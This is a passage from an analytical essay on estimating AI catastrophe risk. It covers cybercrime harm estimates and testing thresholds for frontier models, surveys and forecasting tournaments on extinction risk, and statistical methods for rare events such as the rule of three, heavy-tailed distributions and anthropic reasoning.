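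Setting the benefits for defenders to zero matters more. A model that can find weaknesses in software can also help the owners repair them, so leaving this out pushes the estimate up. Anterola and colleagues say so. They also think AI-assisted defence is most advanced against the common attacks that make up 73% of their total, but they cite no measurement of this.

They therefore describe the $67.9 billion as an upper bound, but another omission biases the estimate downward. Their general formula lets AI raise every attacker's success rate, while the calculation applies the higher rates only to the extra attacks. If existing criminals also reached those rates in the six less sophisticated types of attack, the total would be about $164 billion. That is an extreme case, since not every criminal would adopt the model at once, but the bias from this omission could still be larger than the bias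 from ignoring defence.

How much these errors matter depends on the safeguard. Anterola and colleagues assume that ordinary safety filters would reduce the $67.9 billion to $39.3 billion, which would make them worth up to $28.6 billion a year. If the model had failed every run, the filters would still be worth about $20 billion a year. Filters that cost less than that are worth buying in either case.

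The result is less clear-cut when only vetted customers can use the model. Anterola and colleagues estimate that the remaining harm would be $0.32 billion a year, below their threshold of $1 billion, which they borrow from California's definition of a catastrophic risk. The estimate rises to about $0.8 billion if existing attackers also improve, and to about $1.6 billion if cybercrime costs $1 trillion to begin with, so a few errors in the same direction are enough to change the conclusion. The estimate also assumes that vetting prevents 99.9% of the harm from the least skilled criminals, which nobody has measured.

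### How testers correct for these errors

One correction is a safety margin, which means acting before a result reaches the level that would be dangerous. Anthropic tested how much its models improved experts' written plans for biological work, and treated a twofold improvement as the level of concern. Anterola and colleagues report scores of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no published uncertainty intervals, so the true value for the second model could easily have been above 2. A threshold of 1.5 would have flagged both models, but it would also delay some harmless ones.

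Developers can also take precautions without a definite result, as several did in 2025. Anthropic provisionally treated Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI applied its "High" classification to GPT-5 while saying it lacked definitive evidence. Such decisions protect against an underestimate, but they don't show how large it might be.

Repeated testing reduces the role of chance. A model that succeeds in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of failing ten runs in a row, but an attacker who can try a hundred times would find it very useful. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5% because it failed all ten runs. At the usual 95% confidence, ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. Testers would need 59 failures in a row to rule out a rate above 5%.

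Anterola and colleagues propose that companies strengthen their safeguards once the confidence interval for a model's success rate on the simulated network lies entirely above zero. The testers would fix the number of runs and the token budget in advance, so that a company couldn't get a better result by choosing a smaller test. With the proposed type of interval, a single success is always enough to trigger the rule, so its sensitivity depends almost entirely on the number of runs. With ten runs, it would miss the model with a 5% success rate more often than not.

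Retesting a model also catches changes between versions. The first version of Mythos Preview had half the success rate of the later one, so a company that tested only the first would have underestimated the later version's success rate.

Extrapolating from a trend corrects for the age of a test result. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete was doubling every eight months, which means a length measured six months ago should be multiplied by about 1.7. In February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raises the multiplier to about 2.4. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. The 4.7-month estimate didn't depend on one unusual model, since leaving out any one earlier model changes it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It was too slow because progress had sped up. An extrapolated result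 is usually more accurate than an old one, but it is still too low when progress is accelerating.

Anterola and colleagues use a trend differently for AI that speeds up AI research, where they see no way to estimate the harm. They suggest extra safeguards if a company's models improve at five times the past rate for at least three months on an index that combines many tests. By their calculation, Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors at about 2.7 times the past rate. They insist that the past rate must come from a fixed period. If each new model were added to the baseline, a steady acceleration would raise the baseline too and might never trigger the safeguards.

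## Surveys and forecasts of AI catastrophe

Capability tests can only measure models that already exist, so estimates of the probability of a future catastrophe, which Jones and others need for their models of optimal spending, come mostly from asking people. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with superforecasters, people who have a good record of predicting events over short periods. Typical answers range from 0.38% to 10%, but they cover different periods and different kinds of catastrophe.

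### What AI researchers answer

In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. It randomly divided them into three groups. The first gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second gave the probability that people's inability to control AI would cause this outcome, and the third gave the probability that AI would cause it within 100 years. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods.

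The question about losing control had the higher median. This is odd, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, which includes it. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the answers evidently depend on what a question brings to mind. People may overlook loss of control when asked the general question, or naming it may make it seem more likely.

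AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%. The mean was 18.3%, up from 16.2% in 2023.

The median therefore doubled while the mean rose by only about an eighth, probably because people favour round numbers. Suppose 51 of 100 people answer 5% or less and the other 49 answer 10% or more, so that the median is 5%. If two people change their answer from 5% to 10%, the median jumps to 10%. The real survey was close to this tipping point. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which covers the 2023 survey, found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, depending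 on the question. In 2024 the share was 51% across the three versions. Anyone who doubled a safety budget because the median had doubled would be reacting to a fairly small change of opinion.

Other surveys found less concern. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) mentions one that asked researchers a similar question and found a median of 2%. Portfolio describes another, of more than 4,000 researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The 3% result doesn't contradict the other results, because a person can think that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

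### Forecasters and expert panels

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 on the risk of extinction and other catastrophes. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses a language model to write summaries, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The site reports that the superforecasters estimated a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, while the experts estimated 3%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an Australian trade report, also gives a figure near 3% for the tournament.

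The organisers had hoped the two groups would learn from each other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the participants worked in teams and competed for cash prizes, but their estimates of most risks did not converge. After four months of argument, the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

The institute now also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In late spring 2026, it asked the panel for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article (2026). Answers should be higher than for extinction, since many disasters could kill a tenth of humanity without killing everyone. Bloomberg called these surveys the best attempt it knew of and concluded that AI probably won't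 kill everyone, but that the odds are still worryingly high.

The panel's results are easy to misread. For one question, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report at first presented as a 23% probability of rapid progress. Comments on *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute corrected the wording after a critic objected. The expected share of the panel can differ greatly from the probability of rapid progress. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, even though every expert would be certain that most of the panel would not choose it.

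IDM mainly discusses a study in which MIT researchers asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and saw each other's reasoning between rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The researchers counted as a catastrophe anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or enormous damage to democracy or privacy, which helps explain why the results sound far more alarming than the tournament's. Anterola and colleagues attribute $67.9 billion a year in extra cybercrime to public access to one model. That would pass the financial threshold in about 18 months if losses are counted cumulatively.

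The 18 risks are also hard to combine. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they would all happen together or not at all, it would be 10%. The categories overlap a good deal, so the true figure is somewhere between the two, which is a very wide range for setting a budget.

### From a century to ten years

A forecast to 2100 can't go straight into a model that covers ten years. The simplest conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year. If the probability over *T* years is *p*, the probability over ten years is then

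1 − (1 − p)^(10/T).

The tournament's 3% covered 78 years, so it becomes 1 − 0.97^(10/78), or about 0.4%.

A constant risk is not very plausible, though, because most of the feared catastrophes need AI much more powerful than today's. An alternative is to assume that any catastrophe would come as soon as such AI arrives. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, 18 years later. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant until then, there is a 1 − 0.5^(10/18) = 32% chance that it comes within ten years. About a third of the total risk would therefore fall in the first decade.

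| Forecast | Original answer | Ten-year risk if every year is equally risky | Ten-year risk if catastrophe follows AI's arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| Experts, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% within 100 years | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | 10%, no period given | 1.0% (treated as 100 years) | 3.2% |

The last column applies the researchers' date to everyone, although the superforecasters may have expected powerful AI much later. The researchers' own date is also unreliable. When AI Impacts asked them when machines could automate every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, the 50% date was 2098. Using that date puts only 9% of the risk in the first decade and reduces the 10% in the bottom row to 0.9%.

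Jones's 1% baseline is thus close to what the researchers' 10% implies if the risk is spread over a century, but only a third of what it implies if catastrophe follows powerful AI. With all ten years of cost included, the best budget in his model is zero if the risk is below about 2.4%, so the choice of conversion can determine whether the best budget is above zero.

Converting forecasts to the same time period can reverse their order. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from people who have worked at AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, while Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a period. If Irving meant a century with the same risk every year, his ten-year figure would be 6.7%, lower than Hubinger's.

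### Dangers that are hard to imagine

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. Davies and Roy-Stang point out in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025) that nobody can remember an event that wiped out humanity. People may therefore underestimate the chance of one.

Forecasters may also overlook how small chances add up. In one experiment, participants could bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, or on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red. They consistently chose the second bet, although it had a 48% chance of winning and the first had 52%. Extinction resembles the first bet, since any one of many possible causes would be enough. If AI could cause extinction in ten independent ways, each with a 0.5% chance, the total chance would be 4.9%. A forecaster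 who thought of only three of them would estimate 1.5%, a bias factor of more than 3.

Detailed stories can make an event seem more likely than it is. Davies and Roy-Stang cite an experiment in which 85% of participants thought that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In a recent replication, 58% did. Similarly, someone who has just read a vivid account of a laboratory losing control of its AI may overestimate the probability of that scenario while still overlooking other ways a catastrophe could happen.

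Repetition can also raise estimates, because people tend to believe what they hear often. The 2024 survey took place long before September 2026, when people in the industry were predicting disaster almost every day. Hearing those warnings so often could by itself raise the numbers in a survey taken now, though the incidents behind the warnings are also real evidence.

*Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, originally part of a 2018 research draft, selects biases found in experiments that other researchers have replicated. One is neglect of scale. A person might give $50 to protect a village from a flood and only $60 to protect a whole country. This would distort a survey that asked people how much to spend on AI safety. It matters less for the surveys described here, in which respondents give only a probability and the economist supplies the number of victims.

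### Forecasts that time has tested

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction, but some forecasts of AI progress can now be compared with what happened. According to Longterm Wiki, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI reached that standard in 2025. One such miss proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. But AI researchers have also revised their forecasts toward faster progress. In the 2016 survey, they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

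If forecasters used all the available evidence, they would be about as likely to move the date later as earlier. Three moves in the same direction could be chance, and the sample also changed in 2023, when AI Impacts began inviting researchers from six venues instead of two. Still, the pattern fits the anchoring experiments that Davies and Roy-Stang describe, in which people, including experts, start from a first number and adjust it too little.

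Whether people who underestimate AI's abilities also underestimate its harm depends on the period. The risk over a given period is

chance that dangerous AI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does.

Underestimating the speed of AI progress matters much more for a ten-year budget than for a forecast to 2100. Suppose a forecaster thinks that dangerous AI has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives. The ten-year risk is then 0.5%. If the true chance of arrival is 40%, the risk is 2%, four times the forecaster's estimate. Over the rest of the century, the same forecaster might put the chance of arrival at 80% when it is really 95%. Correcting that error raises the risk only from 4% to 4.75%.

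The chance of catastrophe once AI arrives could change as well. Faster progress raises it by leaving less time for safety research, but can also lower it by producing better defences and better tools for checking what AI systems do. The superforecasters' 0.38% may also reflect a belief that humanity would be hard to wipe out, and an AI winning a mathematics medal is not evidence against that belief.

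The surveys give some support to treating when advanced AI arrives and how dangerous it is as separate questions. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers brought their estimated arrival date forward by 12 years, but their median risk estimate stayed at 5%. Forecasters could check whether their own risk estimates depend on the arrival date by answering a conditional question, such as how likely extinction is if machines outperform people at everything by 2035.

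### Who answers

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey, and about 10% did in 2024. If worried people are more likely to respond, the medians are too high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large such an effect can be, reporting a mean answer of 50.5% when the organisers of an event at Harvard asked a similar question of an audience that had chosen to attend.

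AI Impacts argues that its own survey avoids most of this problem. The invitation mentions the future of AI progress but not its dangers, and about 95% of people who answer one question finish the survey. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 described the social impact of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest. Even if all of them were campaigners who answered above the median, leaving them out would move the median down to roughly the 45th percentile of the original answers, which was still 5%. The median among researchers who had barely thought about the subject was also 5%.

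This is a good reply to the claim that a few enthusiasts produced the result, but a weaker one to doubts about the 85% who didn't take part, since a researcher who finds the whole subject silly might ignore any email about the future of AI. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who declined to take part why they had done so. Twelve responded, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent what they thought such research would lead to. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are far too few to show what the rest think.

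Some known differences bias the estimates in the opposite direction. People who studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond in 2023, but those who did gave higher risk estimates. Women were also less likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, though they made up only about a tenth of those invited. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less than they used to. Several of them have given high estimates in public, but they are a selected group too. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*, a Czech report on interviews with 12 current and former staff, notes that the interviewees were found through the interviewers' own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented.

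*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. Learning about a danger may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more inclined to learn about it. If the second explanation is right, counting only well-informed experts would make the estimate worse, because it would over-represent people who were already worried.

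Critics have also asked whether AI Impacts wants results that please its funders. It answers that funding for this kind of work is easy to find and that it pays much of what it raises to respondents, at about $50 each. These points make deliberate distortion unlikely, but a group that cares about extinction will still tend to ask about it, and the choice of question affects which results people quote.

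### Extinction and disempowerment

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines in January 2024 reported researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The survey question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the probability refers to extinction alone, and that the share may be low because some respondents wrote about other outcomes.

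Survey answers that combine extinction with disempowerment are biased upward when used in a model in which the catastrophe kills everyone. Suppose a researcher answers 10% but means a 2.5% chance of extinction and a 7.5% chance of disempowerment. If disempowerment is half as bad as extinction, the answer is equivalent to a 6.25% chance of extinction, and the bias factor is 0.625. If people would value survival under a permanent AI dictatorship at nothing, there is no bias. The surveys don't measure how bad respondents think disempowerment would be.

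### Percentages and one-in-X

Someone who thinks extinction from AI is extremely unlikely may still write 1% or 5%, because those look like small numbers. An experiment from the 2022 tournament, which AI Impacts describes in its *FAQ*, suggests that this could greatly inflate estimates. The researchers gave a group examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to write their answer as "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower.

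A fall of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. To pass the test from Jones's values, a billion dollars of spending must reduce the risk by about 4 in 10 million if only American lives count, so it would fail even if it removed the whole risk.

AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents mistakenly reported tiny probabilities as much larger ones. A researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% and rounded to a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant something tiny. Those who had thought a lot about the subject should have been the most likely to notice such an error, but they gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

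The experiment is hard to interpret because it changed two things at once. The lightning example may have helped people understand small probabilities, or it may have given them a very small number to start from. Researchers could find out by using the "1 in X" format with other examples, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a particular number on a die. If answers rose sharply, the examples would be the main influence on them, and neither format would reveal a stable belief. That seems quite likely for members of the public, who may never have thought about the question.

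Even experts may have no precise number in mind. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), and added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

### Combining the answers

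A few high answers can pull the mean far above the median. Suppose ten researchers answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 50% and 90%. The median is 5% and the mean is 17.9%, close to the actual 2023 survey results. Without the two highest answers, the mean would be 4.9%.

If each of the ten people were equally likely to be right, the mean would still be the expected risk, which is what a government in Jones's model should act on. The median is the same whether the most worried person said 90% or 11%. But if the high answers come from people who misread the question or wanted to make a point, the mean is too high.

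A compromise is to average the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by multiplying them together and taking the tenth root, which gives 8.2% in the example. Extreme answers affect this result less than they affect the mean, though a single answer of exactly 0% or 100% breaks the method. None of the three methods is neutral, and readers of a report that gives only one of the three numbers can't see that they differ by more than a factor of 3.

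Adding more forecasters improves an estimate only if they bring new information. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models were probably trained on the same published surveys, so their agreement provides very little evidence about the risk.

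### Scoring forecasters and asking better questions

Forecasters who have done well on questions with known answers may deserve more weight on questions that are still unresolved. A common penalty for forecast errors is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For the mathematics medal, the penalty for the superforecasters' 2.3% is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95, and the penalty for a forecast of 10% would have been 0.81.

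Suppose, for illustration, that the tournament's experts had given the medal a 10% chance. They would have assigned the true outcome about 4.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did. A reader who trusted both groups equally would start with an average extinction risk of 1.7%, and weighting the experts 4.3 times as heavily would raise it to 2.5%. One question is far too little evidence for that increase, particularly since anyone who always predicts dramatic change would have done well on it. A fair comparison must also include questions where the dramatic change did not happen.

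More forecasts can be checked later. According to Portfolio, LEAP's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median is 10%. The outcomes of such forecasts can show whether experts or the public better predict how quickly AI spreads. They are weaker evidence about who better predicts whether AI kills people, so a correction for forecasts that expect AI to advance too slowly should apply mainly to the chance that dangerous AI arrives.

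Davies and Roy-Stang also review ways to reduce the biases. Telling people about anchoring doesn't protect them from it, but having them list reasons why the first number is irrelevant helps, and so does paying them for accuracy. In the replication of the Linda experiment, small payments cut the error rate from 58% to 33%. Letting people consult one other participant reduced it to 34%, and letting them consult two reduced it to 17%.

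These problems have a correct answer, which people can usually recognize once somebody points it out. The question of extinction from AI has no such answer yet, which may be why the tournament's participants argued for months without agreeing. The remedies should work better on the parts of a forecast that involve plain logic. A survey could ask each person to list several ways AI might cause a catastrophe and estimate the chance of each before giving a total, and then point out any total that is lower than one of those estimates. It could also ask separately about extinction and disempowerment, ask about the next ten years as well as the next century, and have half the respondents answer in percentages and the other half in the form "1 in X".

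## Estimating catastrophes that have not yet happened

Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of ten or more, so an estimate that relied less on opinion would be useful. Surgeons, physicists and climate economists also have to judge the risk of events they have never seen, and most of the statistical arguments about such events come from their fields rather than AI research.

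### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a surgeon has performed a new operation 100 times and no patient has died. The death rate may be zero, but it could also be 1%, since at that rate there would still be a 37% chance of no deaths in 100 operations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminds surgeons that after *n* cases without a bad outcome, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/*n*, which is 3% in this example.

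The 3 comes from the chance of a clean record. If catastrophes happen at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−λn). This drops to 5% when λn = 3.0, so the upper bound on the rate is

λ = 3/n.

About four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT without an AI catastrophe. The 95% upper bound is therefore 3/4, or 0.75 catastrophes a year. Eypasch and colleagues recommend their rule only for more than 30 cases, because with fewer cases a rate and a probability are no longer nearly the same. A rate of 0.75 a year corresponds to a 53% chance of at least one catastrophe in any given year, so four years without one can't rule out even a 50% yearly risk at 95% confidence.

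Four years without a catastrophe should move someone only modestly between plausible values of the yearly risk. Such a record has a 96% chance of occurring if the yearly risk is 1%, and a 66% chance if it is 10%. Someone who initially thought the two values equally likely should now give the lower one a 59% probability. Bringing the 95% upper bound on the yearly risk down to 0.1%, which is roughly Jones's baseline of 1% over ten years, would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

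AI companies can count test runs or conversations instead of years, which gives them a much larger sample. By the rule of three, a billion runs without a disaster give a 95% upper bound of about 3 in a billion on the chance of disaster in each run. But the rule assumes that the runs are independent and that future runs will resemble past ones. If the danger is a flaw that appears only in the next model, a billion runs of the current one provide little evidence about it.

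The rule also assumes that every event gets noticed. If people notice only a share *r* of events, the bound becomes 3/(r × n). A developer that would detect one in five breaches and has found none in ten years can rule out only rates above 1.5 a year, rather than above 0.3.

A clean record is even weaker evidence of low risk if the risk is rising. If the risk doubles every year, four years without a catastrophe count as only 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.875 years at the latest level. The upper bound is then 1.6 expected catastrophes for the latest year and 3.2 for the next, which rules out almost nothing. The record may also be clean because precautions worked.

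Treating a clean record as zero risk underestimates any real risk. After n years without a catastrophe, 3/n is the approximate 95% upper bound on the annual rate, and using it as the estimate is also a mistake. If the true rate is one catastrophe in a thousand years, four years without one would give an estimate of 0.75 a year, which is 750 times too high.

### When a few events make up most of the harm

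When the distribution of harm has a heavy tail, even a record with hundreds of events can be misleading, because rare, very large events make up much of the average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event exceeds *x* times the smallest size is 1/x^α. The smaller the exponent α, the heavier the tail. If α is above 1, the average is α/(α − 1) times the smallest size, and the share of events larger than the average is

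((α − 1)/α)^α.

With α = 1.2, the average event is 6 times the smallest, and only 11.6% of events are larger than average. Averaging many events only slightly reduces the chance of underestimating the true average. For α between 1 and 2, the share of very large samples whose average is above the true average approaches (α − 1)/α, so when α is 1.2, about five in six samples are still too low.

| Exponent α | True average, in multiples of the smallest event | Share of events above the average | Share of very large samples that overestimate the average |
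|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 7% | 9% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 12% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 19% | 33% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 30% | 50% |

People usually know whether a gigantic event has happened yet, and if it hasn't, their estimate of the average harm is probably too low. This is not a bias in the strict sense, because the few samples that include a gigantic event overestimate the average by enough to balance all the others.

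Suppose the smallest AI incident costs $1 million and α is 1.2, so the true average is $6 million. About one incident in 4,000 costs more than $1 billion, but these incidents account for a quarter of the average. A database of 200 incidents has a 95% chance of containing none of them. The expected average of a database without them is about $4.5 million, a bias factor of 1.3, and most such databases would have a lower average than that.

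Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, developed a correction for deaths in war over the last 2,000 years. They estimate the exponent, which a sample reveals more reliably than the average, and calculate the average from it. One difficulty is that a war can't kill more people than are alive, whereas a Pareto distribution has no upper limit. They therefore move the death tolls to a scale on which the whole world population lies at infinity. If *L* is the smallest war counted and *H* is the world population, a toll of *y* becomes

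z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L)).

Cirillo and Taleb rescale death tolls, fit the heavy tail on the new scale, and then convert the result back. With 8 billion people alive, the rescaling barely changes the tolls of ordinary wars (10 million deaths become 10.006 million), but 7.9 billion deaths become about 35 billion. In his later book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb reports that the corrected average is at least three times the average of the recorded wars.

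The correction assumes that wars far larger than any on record would follow the same pattern as known wars, and its result is sensitive to the exponent. In a simpler version, where wars kill at least 50,000 people and the distribution stops at 8 billion, an exponent of 0.5 gives an average of 20 million deaths and an exponent of 0.6 gives 9 million. Ancient death tolls are also unreliable, although Cirillo and Taleb checked how much errors in them would change the results.

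Another possible objection is that war has changed, so an average over 2,000 years no longer applies. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the gaps between major wars and reject the popular idea of a "long peace". But the gaps are so long that a real change could easily go unnoticed.

This evidence is about war, and harm from AI may follow a different distribution. Even an exponent estimated from today's AI incidents might apply only to present harms such as fraud.

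### Errors in the argument itself

If records are too short, a safety estimate has to come from a calculation, and the calculation may be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on unlikely disasters with very high stakes, such as an accident at a particle collider. The total risk is

(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

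Suppose a calculation puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the calculation is wrong, and the risk would then be 1%, the total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000101,

or about one in 10,000. The bias factor is about 100. Nearly all of the risk comes from the second term, so refining the original calculation would barely change the total, and finding an independent way to check it would be more useful.

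A 1% chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Jones's model, for instance, appears to contain a mismatch of units that is enough to change whether his baseline risk justifies any spending.

The chance of a catastrophe if a calculation is wrong depends on the other evidence, so this reasoning doesn't turn every tiny risk into a serious one. Suppose an engineer calculates that a new toaster has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending civilisation. Using the same two figures of 1% would raise that to one in 10,000, but the second 1% would be far too high. If the calculation were wrong, the toaster would still be about as safe as other toasters, because the evidence that they are safe doesn't depend on the calculation.

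If the argument is flawed, the risk estimate should therefore be whatever it would have been without the argument. People have plenty of evidence about toasters but very little about a new physics experiment or an AI system more capable than any before it, so for the experiment or the AI system this number is mostly a guess. It also determines the answer. Changing it from 1% to one in 10,000 would reduce the total in the first example to two in a million. The formula is still valid despite this objection, but anyone who uses it has to defend that number separately.

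Doubt about an argument can also lower an estimate. Suppose an argument implies a 20% risk but has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 2% if it is wrong. The overall estimate is then 11%.

For AI, the formula matters most to people who think the risk is extremely small. LeCun puts it below 0.01%. Someone who sees a 10% chance that his reasons are wrong, and who would in that case accept the 5% median from the 2023 survey of researchers, should put the risk at about 0.5%, or about 50 times LeCun's upper limit. This counts the chance of error twice if LeCun has already allowed for it, as a person's considered judgment should. A calculated probability leaves out the chance of a mistake in the calculation.

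### Looking back from a surviving planet

In 1983, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders were safe because cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for 4.5 billion years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, object that nobody would be here to notice if one of those collisions had destroyed the Earth. People can only observe histories that they or their ancestors survived, so the worst events are missing from the record however often they happen.

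Suppose that an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 have the eruption and 50 of those keep their people. Another 500 have no eruption. People are left on 550 planets, and on only 50 of them, or 9.1%, do they find an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. In general, if *P* is the chance of the event and *Q* is the chance of surviving it, the true chance exceeds the share of survivors who see the event by a factor of

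(1 − P + P × Q)/Q.

The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on the historical record for events that would certainly kill everyone.

Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survivors don't need this correction. He agrees that survivors will tend to see unusually few eruptions, but points out that long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. In his analysis the two effects cancel, so the recorded frequency is a good estimate.

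In an example with one eruption in 11 periods, the observed frequency is 1 in 11, and the correction would raise it to 1 in 2. The table uses Thomas's reasoning to compare the two possibilities.

| | If the true chance is 1 in 11 | If the true chance is 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 9.9% | 39% |
| Both happen | 3.9% | 0.05% |

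The whole record favours the lower chance by a factor of about 70. Survival favours it by a factor of about 280, while the second row alone favours the higher chance by a factor of 4.

The two sides disagree about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence. Ćirković and colleagues take survival as given before they look at the record, since nobody could have observed anything else. Thomas asks what a Martian would conclude from watching the Earth. She would have existed whatever happened here, so she can count humanity's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. People on Earth know the same facts about its history, except that they also know they are the Earthlings, and Thomas sees no reason why this should change the estimate.

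Thomas compares the dispute to two studies of diet. A researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing from the fact that none of them died young. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, the diet would look very good. Neither study matches humanity's situation exactly, so the analogy can't settle the matter. Thomas also acknowledges that his answer depends on the contested question of whether people should match their beliefs to known chances before or after considering which observer they are. He argues for matching them in ordinary situations, where people already know who they are.

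The size of the disagreement varies. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the ages of planets to estimate how often a cosmic event might destroy everything in its neighbourhood, a method meant to avoid the survival problem. According to Thomas, they concluded with 95% confidence that such events are typically at least 2.5 billion years apart. Without any correction, he gets 4.5 billion years, essentially by applying the 3/n rule to the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, so the correction changes the answer by a factor of only 1.8.

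Ćirković and colleagues mention AI as a human-made risk but mainly analyze natural hazards. They say that deep history usually reveals little about human-made risks. Thomas also uses natural examples, including volcanoes and cosmic events. For AI, the dispute has almost no practical effect. If Thomas is right, surviving four years shows only that the rate of extinction from AI is below about 0.75 a year, and if he is wrong, it doesn't show even that. For disasters that humanity would almost certainly survive, both sides would give nearly the same estimate. If a disaster had a 50% chance of happening and humanity had a 99% chance of surviving it, the correction for survival would be half a percent.

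### Can the expected loss be infinite?

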